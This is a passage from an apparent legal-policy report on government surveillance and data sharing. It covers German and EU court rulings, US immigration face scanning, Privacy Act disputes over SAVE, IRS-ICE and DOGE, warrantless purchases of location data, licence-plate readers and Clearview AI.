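According to the court, how much justification the police need depends on the amount and kind of data and the method of analysis. A simple search for connections between a few files needs relatively little. Open-ended analysis that produces profiles or suspicions about individuals is permissible only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. The judges considered self-learning systems a particular risk because such systems can develop their own patterns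 in ways that are hard to trace. Both laws let police analyse almost unlimited data to prevent future crimes, even when there is no such danger.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to fix its own. Its parliament passed a narrower version that summer, so the police kept their platform. Other states then wrote laws with the ruling in mind. Bavaria authorised Palantir-based analysis in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg in 2025, and the federal interior ministry has drafted similar powers for the federal police. The Society for Civil Rights, the Berlin group behind the original case, has also challenged Bavaria's law.

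The ruling constrained Hamburg and, to a lesser extent, Hesse, but across Germany more police forces may now use such software than when the court ruled. Similarly, losing *Bridges* over missing rules led the police to write them. But under the German ruling, a state legislature cannot authorise unlimited analysis just by describing it precisely.

### Self-learning systems and airline passengers

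The EU's Court of Justice dealt with self-learning software more directly in June 2022. A 2016 directive requires airlines to give governments the booking records of passengers flying into or out of the EU. Police units check the records against databases and against "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, argued that this was mass surveillance of travellers.

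The court upheld the directive but interpreted it very narrowly. States may not apply it to every flight within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat, and may not keep everyone's records for five years. A person must review each match, which is clearly necessary because at least five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be of no interest, according to figures before the court.

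The court reasoned that "pre-determined" criteria rule out machine learning that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human review. It added that some AI systems are so opaque that nobody can say why they flagged a passenger, who then could not effectively contest the result. As with the French traffic analysis, a large language model with fixed weights might avoid the first objection, but it would still fail on the second because its operators could not explain a particular match.

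States have been slow to comply. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law in October 2023, but in March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, was still urging governments to make their systems comply.

### Face scans by US immigration officers

None of these rules apply to American immigration officers. Since 2025 they have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed that June. An officer photographs someone's face with the phone, and the app compares the photo with about 200 million government images, many taken at border crossings. It can return a name, date of birth and immigration records. According to internal documents that 404 Media published, people cannot refuse to be scanned, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

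No federal statute mentions scanning faces on city streets, and the government relies on general powers. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets officers question anyone they believe is a foreigner, without a warrant, about their right to be in the country. Other laws provide for biometric checks on people entering and leaving. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times and that Congress had never authorised such scans away from the border.

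The sharpest contrast with London is in how officers treat a match. The Met tells its officers that an alert alone is not enough to arrest, search or detain anyone. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said immigration officials had told his staff that they treat a match in the app as definitive, and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. The size of the collection makes this riskier. In the laboratory tests, a watchlist ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches, and the collection's 200 million images are 20,000 times as many as the longer watchlist held.

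In February 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban immigration agencies from using the app or any other face recognition and make them delete the data they have collected. Under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, a person scanned by officers could at least demand that they show why the scan was strictly necessary. In the United States, she would first have to persuade a judge that a general power to ask questions does not include a power to scan her face.

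## Sharing records between agencies under the US Privacy Act

Mobile Fortify reuses photographs that officers took to check travellers at the border. The Privacy Act is the main federal law on whether one part of the US government may reuse records that another part collected.

Congress wrote the Privacy Act partly to prevent a national database. In the 1960s, officials proposed a computer centre that would merge agencies' data, probably using Social Security numbers, but a public outcry ended the plan. Sooknanan (2026) recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a ruling on a new citizenship database that she considered exactly the kind of data bank Congress had meant to stop.

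That case and two others since 2025 concern pooled data. The agencies matched names and numbers with ordinary software or gave more staff access to files, and none of the rulings depended on the use of AI. The cases matter for AI because a model can analyse only the records an agency has obtained.

### Who and what the Act covers

The Act protects US citizens and lawful permanent residents. Foreign students, temporary workers and people without legal status have no rights under it, though immigration agencies hold a great deal of data on them. The Act binds federal executive agencies but not Congress, the courts or the White House.

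Most of the Privacy Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. Stuessy notes that, in the Justice Department's view, the agency must actually look people up this way, not just be able to. For example, an official who looks through a box of unlabelled photographs hoping to recognise someone is not using a system of records.

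The Privacy Act defines a system of records as one from which an agency retrieves information by name or another personal identifier. This definition suited clerks who searched by name, but an AI system can search by trait instead, for example by finding the angriest writers in a collection of emails. An agency that only searched that way could argue that the emails were not a system of records, though the argument would weaken once officials began looking up the names the software returned. Searching by face probably does trigger the Act, because government guidance from 1975 lists photographs and voiceprints as identifiers.

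An agency may not disclose a record from such a system without the person's written consent, unless one of 12 exceptions applies. Three of them matter most here:

- Need to know: staff of the agency that holds the record may see it if their duties require it. Courts have sometimes extended this to contractors.
- Routine use: the agency may disclose a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for, if it has published a notice saying so.
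- Law-enforcement requests: the head of another agency may ask in writing for a particular part of a record, naming the investigation.

The Act also lets agencies exempt whole systems of records. The FBI and other agencies that mainly do law enforcement can publish a rule exempting their criminal files from most of the Act, and the CIA can do the same for all its records. Any agency can exempt classified records from some duties. These exemptions can remove a person's right to see a file and the agency's duty to keep only relevant information, but they leave the ban on disclosure in place. To share its files, an exempt agency therefore still needs an exception to that ban, usually the one for routine uses.

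### How an agency writes itself a routine use

The agency drafts a notice describing the system, the people whose records it holds and each routine use. It tells Congress and the White House budget office, publishes the notice and gives the public 30 days to comment. The agency does not need Congress or a court to approve the notice.

The only real limit is that the purpose of sharing the records must be compatible with the purpose for which they were collected. Courts have required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two, so publishing a notice of a use does not by itself make it lawful. The government prefers 1987 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which would let an agency set its own limit because a use qualifies if the executive considers it necessary and proper.

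### The SAVE citizenship database

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a service that public bodies use to check whether someone is a citizen or has a particular immigration status. SAVE used to draw on records at DHS and the State and Justice Departments. Users searched for one person at a time and had to enter a DHS number, which most people born in the United States do not have.

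In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to help states check the citizenship of their voters. DHS and the Social Security Administration (SSA) signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new version of SAVE a week later. States could now upload a list of voters with Social Security numbers. SAVE passed the list to the SSA, which sent DHS each match with a citizenship code. If the state had supplied only the last four digits of a Social Security number, the SSA also sent the full number. The new system handled more than a million requests a day, according to Sauer's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the government's brief to the Supreme Court.

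DHS and the SSA began sharing records before either had published a notice. DHS's internal reviews in July and September 2025 recorded that the system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. The League of Women Voters, a voting rights organisation, sued that September. DHS's notice on 31 October added "Routine Use L", which let it send records to the SSA and others. The SSA's notice on 12 November added "Routine Use No. 49", which let it send citizenship information to DHS. DHS's new routine uses took effect on the last day for public comments, six months after the two agencies began sharing records.

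The data was also unreliable for this purpose. Suppose a woman gets a Social Security number as a foreign student and later becomes a citizen. She has no duty to tell the SSA until she needs a new card or claims a benefit, so its records may still list her as a foreigner. SAVE would then fail to confirm her citizenship, and her state would ask her for proof. Sooknanan found that states had cancelled the registrations of some League members in this way.

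On 22 June 2026, Sooknanan set the new system aside. She held that it broke the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, and the Privacy Act's rules on disclosure and notice. The SSA had collected the data to run benefits and establish who could work, and checking voters was not compatible with those purposes. The government argued that the SSA issues Social Security numbers and does not collect them. Sooknanan replied that the SSA collects a record whenever it attaches a number to the details on someone's application.

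DHS disabled the new features, but in July a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore access for Florida and three other states. The court was enforcing the settlement of an earlier lawsuit, in which the states had complained that the old SAVE could not answer most of their questions. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's order. The majority relied on the Social Security Act and did not rule on the Privacy Act.

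Three weeks later, the Supreme Court did suspend it in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority accepted that the League probably had the right to sue, but thought it would probably lose because of section 1373, part of a 1996 immigration law. That section bars officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship or immigration status information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The Court reasoned that a ban on obstructing the exchange must also authorise the exchange, since officials would otherwise have to break one law to obey the other. It therefore concluded that section 1373 "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure elsewhere in the Code".

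Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. In her view, section 1373 restrains officials and agencies, but in this case an act of Congress forbade the disclosure. The majority called that distinction illusory because officials are the people who invoke such laws. Sooknanan had also read the section as limiting conduct without granting any power to share, and had cited a 1999 Justice Department opinion on census confidentiality that took a similar view. Read literally, the Court's reasoning might also permit the disclosure of citizenship answers in census surveys.

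The order is temporary, and the Court has ruled only on the likely outcome. The order lasts until the D.C. Circuit rules on the appeal and the Supreme Court finishes any review. In the meantime, every state can use the database, which became available to them again less than six weeks before the November elections.

### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) works under a stricter secrecy law than the Privacy Act, section 6103 of the tax code. An agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax can get a taxpayer's address from the IRS, but its written request must already contain the person's name and an address. The IRS may give the address only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case, who may use it only for that case.

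In 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which sent a file on about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS returned 47,289 last known addresses. For 42,695 of them, its software had matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing addresses. The software checked only that ICE's address field held a five- or nine-digit number that might be a zip code, so it accepted entries such as "Unknown Address". One ICE employee received all the results.

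Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the practice on 21 November 2025 in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a case brought by a tax advice charity, a small business association and two unions. She later concluded that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. The IRS estimated that under 5% of the 47,289 requests, or fewer than about 2,400, had visibly incomplete addresses. The judge's figure was higher because she counted every case in which the IRS had failed to check the address ICE supplied, even if that address turned out to be adequate.

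The D.C. Circuit has ruled on the sharing twice, first on the agencies' written agreement and then on the procedure the IRS actually used. In February 2026 Edwards (2026), writing for the court in a different lawsuit, refused to block the agreement. The statute plainly lets the IRS disclose addresses in answer to a proper request, and the court would not add a numerical limit that Congress had left out. In September another panel upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order because the IRS's procedure departed from both the agreement and the statute. The procedure neither required ICE to supply an address nor limited the answers to staff working on each case.

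The two rulings are compatible. ICE can obtain 1.28 million addresses if it makes 1.28 million proper requests, each tied to a criminal investigation and an officer personally engaged in it. The government argued that an officer could meet this last condition even if the investigation began with a high-level view of the data. If the court had accepted this, one analyst with a language model could have counted as the investigator in a million cases. Kollar-Kotelly held that the statute's wording excludes people who merely pass information along.

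In February 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts also barred ICE from viewing or using the addresses it already had, a weaker remedy than deletion. The government appealed, and the First Circuit, the appeals court for that region, scheduled argument for 7 October. The government argues that the law authorises the disclosures and that the challengers cannot sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*).

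### DOGE and the Social Security files

The third dispute concerned access within a single agency. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led, sought access to the SSA's systems through staff it had placed there. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data* reports that the data included tax and earnings records, birth and marriage certificates, and bank details. In *SSA v. AFSCME*, Jackson adds medical histories from insurance claims, including mental health treatment and HIV tests.

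Since the records would stay inside the SSA, the agency did not need a routine use and relied on the need-to-know exception instead. Two unions and a retirees' group disputed that DOGE's staff needed nearly all the records. On 17 April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland restricted DOGE's access, finding that the government had not explained why it needed "unprecedented, unfettered access", as ABA Journal's *Is Supreme Court giving US preferential treatment?* reports. The full regional appeals court refused to suspend her order. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended it while the case continued, with Jackson, Sotomayor and Kagan opposed. Jackson objected that the majority was handing over the data before any court could decide whether the access was lawful.

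Hollander's order lasted seven weeks. A court can't easily undo this kind of access, because staff who have read or copied a file still know what was in it.

### The government's reasons for sharing

In the DOGE case, the government argued that it could not root out waste and fraud if judges kept out the people whose job was to find it. Matching records can be useful, as when agencies check payments against death records, and finding an unexpected pattern of fraud may require looking at many files that turn out to show no wrongdoing. Hollander did not dispute the aim, but she wanted the government to explain why DOGE needed so much identifiable data to pursue it.

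For SAVE, the government also relied on Section 1373, which requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. States must by law keep their voter rolls accurate, and the old system was of limited help because it could not check most people born in the country. Five states had sued over how little it told them. Sooknanan replied that DHS had answered such requests since 1996 without the SSA's data, and that to "verify" means to establish that something is true, which out-of-date records cannot do. The Supreme Court gave more weight to DHS's duty to answer, and left the government free to use the tool it thinks best.

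The judges in the tax case were the least sympathetic to the government. When it objected that the order would hinder criminal investigations, the D.C. Circuit called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The court held that the government had no legitimate interest in investigating crimes by breaking the statute.

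### Why the tax law has held better

| | SAVE | Tax addresses | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the data | SSA to DHS, with answers to states | IRS to ICE | Within the SSA |
| Main law | Social Security Act and Privacy Act | Section 6103 | Privacy Act |
| How long a court order held | Three months, with access restored to four states after about two weeks | From November 2025, upheld in September 2026 | Seven weeks |
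| Constraint? | No | Yes, so far | No |

Section 6103 sets specific requirements, so a judge can compare ICE's file with the statute and see that the address is missing. Under the Privacy Act, sharing can depend on whether two purposes are compatible or whether an employee needs a record, and an agency can nearly always argue that the standard is met.

Breaking the tax law also carries heavier penalties. The D.C. Circuit warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure. The Privacy Act has penalties too, but it does not expressly let courts halt unlawful sharing. To stop it, challengers have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for contesting agency decisions, and the government argues that they cannot. Sooknanan rejected that argument, relying on a 1988 appeals court ruling, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The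 tax law also covers more people. Public Citizen, a consumer group that brought the February case, points out that noncitizens have the same privacy rights in their tax returns as citizens do.

Clear drafting is only part of the explanation. The Social Security Act's ban on disclosing numbers is at least as explicit as section 6103, and it persuaded the D.C. Circuit, but the Supreme Court thought section 1373 probably overrode it. The tax law has so far avoided that conflict. Section 1373 covers information "regarding" citizenship or immigration status, and an address reveals neither, though the government could still argue that an address helps to establish someone's status. The appeals court issued its September tax ruling 17 days before the Supreme Court's order on SAVE, so it could not take that order into account.

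### What pooled records make possible

SAVE compares a few fields and returns a status, which computers could do in the 1990s. Lermen and colleagues' software tried to identify people from their writing and often failed, but an agency can match two files by Social Security number with hardly any guesswork. AI changes what the agency can do with the joined records. A model could read a person's earnings, marriages, illnesses and addresses together and answer questions about them that no single agency's file could support.

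The Privacy Act mostly regulates the transfer of records between agencies and places far fewer limits on analysing them afterwards. An employee or contractor may run a model over the records as long as their duties call for it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats such analysis as a separate interference with privacy that requires its own justification, and the Privacy Act has no equivalent. A 1988 amendment does require a written agreement for some computer matching between agencies. It also provides that nothing in it authorises a national data bank, but it does not forbid one.

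Sharing records also spreads their errors. The SSA knew that its citizenship field was reliable only for its own programmes, but a model using a merged file would be given the same code without that warning unless someone had passed it on.

### Testing reform against the three disputes

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has led the House effort to rewrite the Act, with a public consultation in 2025 and a report in 2026. Any rewrite can be tested against the three disputes, because each depended on a different part of the law.

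| Change | SAVE | Tax addresses | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter definition of routine use | Strengthens a claim the trial judge already accepted | No effect | No effect, since the data stayed in one agency |
| Express power for courts to halt unlawful sharing | Removes one government argument | Little effect | Removes one government argument |
| Need to know only for named staff and stated tasks | Little effect | No effect | Gives judges a clear rule to apply |
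| Rights for all noncitizens | Protects more people | No effect, since tax law already covers them | Protects more people |
| Section 1373 made subject to privacy laws | Removes the basis of the Supreme Court's order | Closes off a possible government argument | No effect |

The routine use exception is the Act's most obvious weakness, but a stricter definition alone would probably not have changed any of the three outcomes. Only the last change would clearly have helped in the SAVE case, and it would require amending immigration law, not just the Privacy Act. In the DOGE case, a rule about named staff and stated tasks would have made the violation easier to prove, though the Supreme Court might have suspended the order anyway.

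Congress could also copy section 6103 and require a separate, reasoned request for each person whenever agencies share data. That would have stopped both the SAVE uploads and the IRS file. It would also stop a lot of matching that few people object to, such as the matching used to end pension payments after a death, unless Congress listed those uses as exceptions. The tax law itself is not secure either, because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress could amend the provision in dispute in the courts, and it could do so to permit the bulk sharing that the judges stopped.

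## Buying data instead of demanding it

The tax and citizenship disputes concerned records that people had given to the government, but agencies also buy records that people never gave them. The official term for personal data that a government buys from data brokers or other companies is "commercially available information." It includes detailed histories of where people's phones have been.

Most disputes over these purchases concern how the government obtains data, not AI. Two products in this market, cameras that read licence plates and the face recognition service Clearview AI, do depend on AI.

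### Why a purchase needs no warrant

If the FBI asks a phone company for a week of a customer's location data, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, generally requires a warrant. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars phone and internet companies from giving the government customer records without legal process. If the FBI buys the same week of location data from a broker, the 1986 Act does not apply, because a broker does not carry anyone's calls or messages. Government lawyers contend that the Fourth Amendment does not apply either.

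Warrantless purchases of data rely on a gap in the law rather than an exemption. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, finds that they break no existing statute. They also weaken the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which banned the bulk collection of Americans' records under foreign intelligence law. As Scott (2026) points out in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, an agency can now buy similar records in bulk.

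### From a weather app to an analyst

Suppose the woman lets a weather app read her location. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways the data can leave her phone. A broker may have paid the app's developer to include a software development kit, a small piece of code that reports her location to the broker, sometimes even when she isn't using the app. Or the app may sell advertising space through real-time bidding, an automated auction that sends details of her phone, often with its coordinates, to many possible advertisers. Bidders can keep those details even if they lose the auction.

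Companies then combine the data. Gravy Analytics bought location records from many suppliers, and its subsidiary Venntel sold them to government customers. Venntel advertised more than 15 billion location points a day from over 250 million devices, or about 60 a day for each device. Another company, Babel Street, used Venntel's data in a search tool called Locate X. An analyst can draw a boundary on a map, see every phone that entered the area during a chosen period, and trace each phone's movements for weeks or months before and after.

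Each location point carries an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise a phone without knowing its owner's name. Sellers therefore call the data anonymous, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office is easy to link to a person. A 2013 study of 1.5 million people found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them.

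The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, rejected the claim of anonymity in its December 2024 action against Gravy and Venntel. It alleged that their data identified individuals, and that someone had used phone data to expose a Catholic priest, who then resigned. The FTC's order restricts the sale of sensitive location data, such as records of visits to clinics and churches, but makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

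### The buyers

Lawsuits, procurement records and leaks have revealed some of the purchases, which Resch and Just Security document.

| Buyer | Purchase | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Venntel location data, 2019 and 2020 | Over $2 million |
| CBP | Babel Street subscription, 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | Babel Street contract, 2019 | Over $600,000 |
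| FBI | 5,000 licences for Babel X, which searches social media and other open sources | Up to $27 million |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Venntel software, 2018, soon cancelled | $25,000 |
| Special Operations Command | Location data from apps, including a Muslim prayer app with 98 million downloads | Not disclosed |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone location data, some of it from the United States | Not disclosed |
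| A wing of the Iowa Air National Guard | One year of Locate X | About $35,000 |
| ICE | PenLink's surveillance tools, 2025 | $2.3 million |

Several military branches have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories. The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not said how much. Its dispute with Anthropic was partly about its wish to analyse such data with AI.

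The best evidence of how agencies use the data concerns the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The American Civil Liberties Union sued for records and obtained spreadsheets of about 336,000 location points that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had bought. About a third came from one part of the Southwest over three days. DHS's inspector general reported in September 2023 that CBP, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had all broken the department's privacy policies. CBP's logs for two fiscal years recorded more than 55,000 searches, and one employee had used the data to track coworkers.

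CBP said it ended its contract after the 2023 financial year, and ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data. In autumn 2025, ICE signed a contract with PenLink, whose Webloc tool tracks phones over time and whose Tangles tool uses AI to search social media and hidden parts of the web. ICE's pause lasted less than two years, so the inspector general's criticism did not constrain it for long. EFF, a digital rights organisation, notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has proposed a central marketplace to make it easier for intelligence agencies to buy data.

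### The constitutional argument

The argument that a purchase requires a warrant has four premises:

1. People reasonably expect their phone's location history to remain private.
2. They keep that expectation even though a company holds the records.
3. The government carries out a search when it acquires the records.
4. Buying the records is a way of acquiring them.

The Supreme Court has accepted the first two premises for phone location records. For decades the government could rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply that doctrine to records of the cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain seven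 days or more of these records, but did not decide whether shorter periods require one.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court dealt with shorter periods of location tracking in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had obtained a warrant requiring Google to list the phones within 150 metres. Google first gave them data without names on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search. It reasoned that two hours of location data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not really "share" their movements with a company by using their phones in ordinary ways. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

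The government disputes the third premise, maintaining that both cases limit only compelled disclosure. The Defense Intelligence Agency has said that it does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) reports that most government bodies that have considered the question agree, though some have concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates purchases.

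The government's position has some support in older case law. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not searched or seized anything, because he did only what any customer could do. Data brokers likewise sell to advertisers and hedge funds, and they sell to the FBI voluntarily. On this view, the government should not be the only customer that needs a judge's permission.

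One objection is that searches often involve no compulsion. The FBI did not force anyone to hand anything over when it put a listening device on a phone booth in the 1960s, yet the Supreme Court held that this was a search. A second objection is that the shopkeeper in *Macon* was selling his own magazines, while the broker is selling information about someone else. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, compares this to police paying a landlord for a spare key to a tenant's home. The comparison fits, because the Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot consent to a search on a tenant's behalf. The government could reply that a broker, unlike a landlord, already has the information and is entitled to look at it.

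*Chatrie* contains wording that supports each side. Early on, the majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", which fits the government's reading. But it concluded that they intrude when they "access" a user's location history, and police who buy the data also access it. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that police would now need a warrant whenever they "access any cell-phone location information" held by another company. Read literally, his description would include purchases, but a dissent is not binding.

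Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but for a different reason, one that might help government buyers. He regarded the records as Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie could edit and delete them. Phone users have no such control over a broker's files. The majority also compared Google's records to a personal journal, though *Carpenter* had protected phone company records that hardly any customers look at.

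ICE also argues, in a heavily redacted legal memo that the ACLU obtained, that purchased data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it comes with advertising identifiers, not names or phone numbers. This argument looks weak after *Chatrie*, where the data for the first two stages had no names attached either. But the police in that case eventually got names, and the Court didn't rule on each stage separately.

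Before *Chatrie*, Rahbar (2022) argued in *Laundering Data* that purchases violated *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* strengthens that argument considerably, but no court appears to have decided the question. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) doubt that one will do so soon, since agencies keep their purchases secret and the challenge to the Virginia warrant took seven years to reach its present stage. Published terms for Locate X forbid customers to cite its data in court, so a defendant may never learn that police used it.

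*Chatrie* may have little effect on geofence warrants, the technique it concerned, because Google moved location histories onto users' own phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. That could make data brokers more attractive to investigators.

### Licence-plate readers

Courts are now deciding how far *Chatrie* applies beyond phones. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and use AI to read their plates. Police can search records from cameras far outside their own area. In May 2025, Texas officers searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

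On 1 October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out Flock evidence against Melisa Kyle in a drug trafficking case. A deputy had looked up Kyle's car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill relied repeatedly on *Chatrie* and described such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". The decision broke with a consistent line of rulings for the police and does not bind other courts, according to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026). Flock expects an appeal to overturn the decision.

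In late November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to follow Hill. According to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Lewis reasoned that the cameras record a car only when it passes one, which gives a "snapshot" of its location, and that a judge may not speculate about what Flock's network could become. A California state court had also dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of nearly 500 cameras. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Nishar and Crocker (2026), say in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that they will appeal.

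The facts partly support Lewis. Cameras recorded Kyle's car about twice a day, compared with 101 daily records in *Carpenter* and about 720 in *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court also stressed that phones follow people into private homes, and distinguished an older case in which police had tracked a car only on public roads. But Hill's concern was that a police officer with no suspicion could reconstruct a stranger's movements over a month, and that concern applies even if the car never left the road. Denser camera networks would also weaken the argument that each sighting is only a snapshot. Hill's ruling is not yet a constraint, because so far it has kept evidence out of one trial and left the cameras running.

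### What the intelligence agencies' own framework requires

Intelligence agencies set the main rules for their own data purchases. In May 2024 the ODNI issued a policy framework on commercially available information that calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data. It doesn't list phone location data as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court had already protected such records.

Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset is sensitive, based on whether it holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount about activities that reveal someone's "pattern of life" over an extended period. It also chooses which safeguards to use, such as restricting access, requiring written approval for searches or deleting Americans' details. Just Security points out that the framework does not address how large language models might make those safeguards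 less effective. In the re-identification studies, for example, removing names did little to stop the models from identifying people.

The framework also covers only the intelligence community, which does not include ICE or CBP. Separate rules for AI in national security have become vaguer. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its accompanying safeguards. The replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but doesn't specify how.

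### Bills to require a warrant

Congress could close the gap without waiting for the courts. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would need a warrant to demand. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still have bought the same data. That is a limitation, but a foreign government can't arrest people in the United States or deport them.

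In 2026 supporters tried to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign intelligence law. *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*, from the office of Rep. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, describes one such attempt. The House passed a renewal by 235 to 191, but according to Common Dreams, critics found no meaningful reforms in it. Section 702 lapsed in June without Congress enacting any limit on purchases.

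Two Senate bills still address government purchases of data. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), led by Democrat Ron Wyden, incorporates the 2024 bill, but the heading of that part mentions only federal law enforcement, so local police may fall outside it. The SAFE Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Mike Lee, also addresses purchases, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that senior Democrats wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets, while Wyden was holding out for major reforms. Both bills expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

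In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its own government bodies from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise location, that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain.

### Exemptions for contractors

State privacy laws generally regulate companies and leave governments out. Virginia's and Texas's general privacy laws exempt state agencies and local authorities, and California's covers only businesses. Some state laws also exempt government contractors. Utah's law does not apply to a contractor acting on a government body's behalf, and Washington's health data law exempts contractors processing data for government agencies.

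The most important example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, because it lets individuals sue. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's faceprint or fingerprint, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. It exempts state and local governments, and any contractor "when working for" them. The contractor exemption makes sense because a city could hardly run a fingerprint system if its supplier had to follow rules that the city did not.

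It is unclear how far the exemption extends. A firm that runs a police department's face database is plainly working for the police, but that is much harder to say of a firm that collects everyone's face on its own initiative and later sells searches to the police. The wording also mentions state and local bodies but not federal ones such as ICE.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, is the clearest test of whether a vendor can rely on the government's exemption from privacy law. It copied tens of billions of photographs from websites and social media and converted the faces into numerical codes. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software finds matching photographs and links to where they appeared. No government had to collect the photographs, and almost none of the people in them are suspects.

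Illinois's exemption did not protect Clearview from lawsuits. The ACLU sued in 2020, and in a May 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to anyone in Illinois, including the police. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the people affected a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, because the company could not afford to pay them in cash. Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states, and ICE signed a new contract with it in September 2025.

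The UK's regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. By then the company had no British customers. The First-tier Tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's service helped its customers monitor people's behaviour, which would normally bring a foreign company under UK law. But those customers were foreign police and national security bodies and their contractors. The tribunal considered their work outside the law's scope, which in effect excluded Clearview too.

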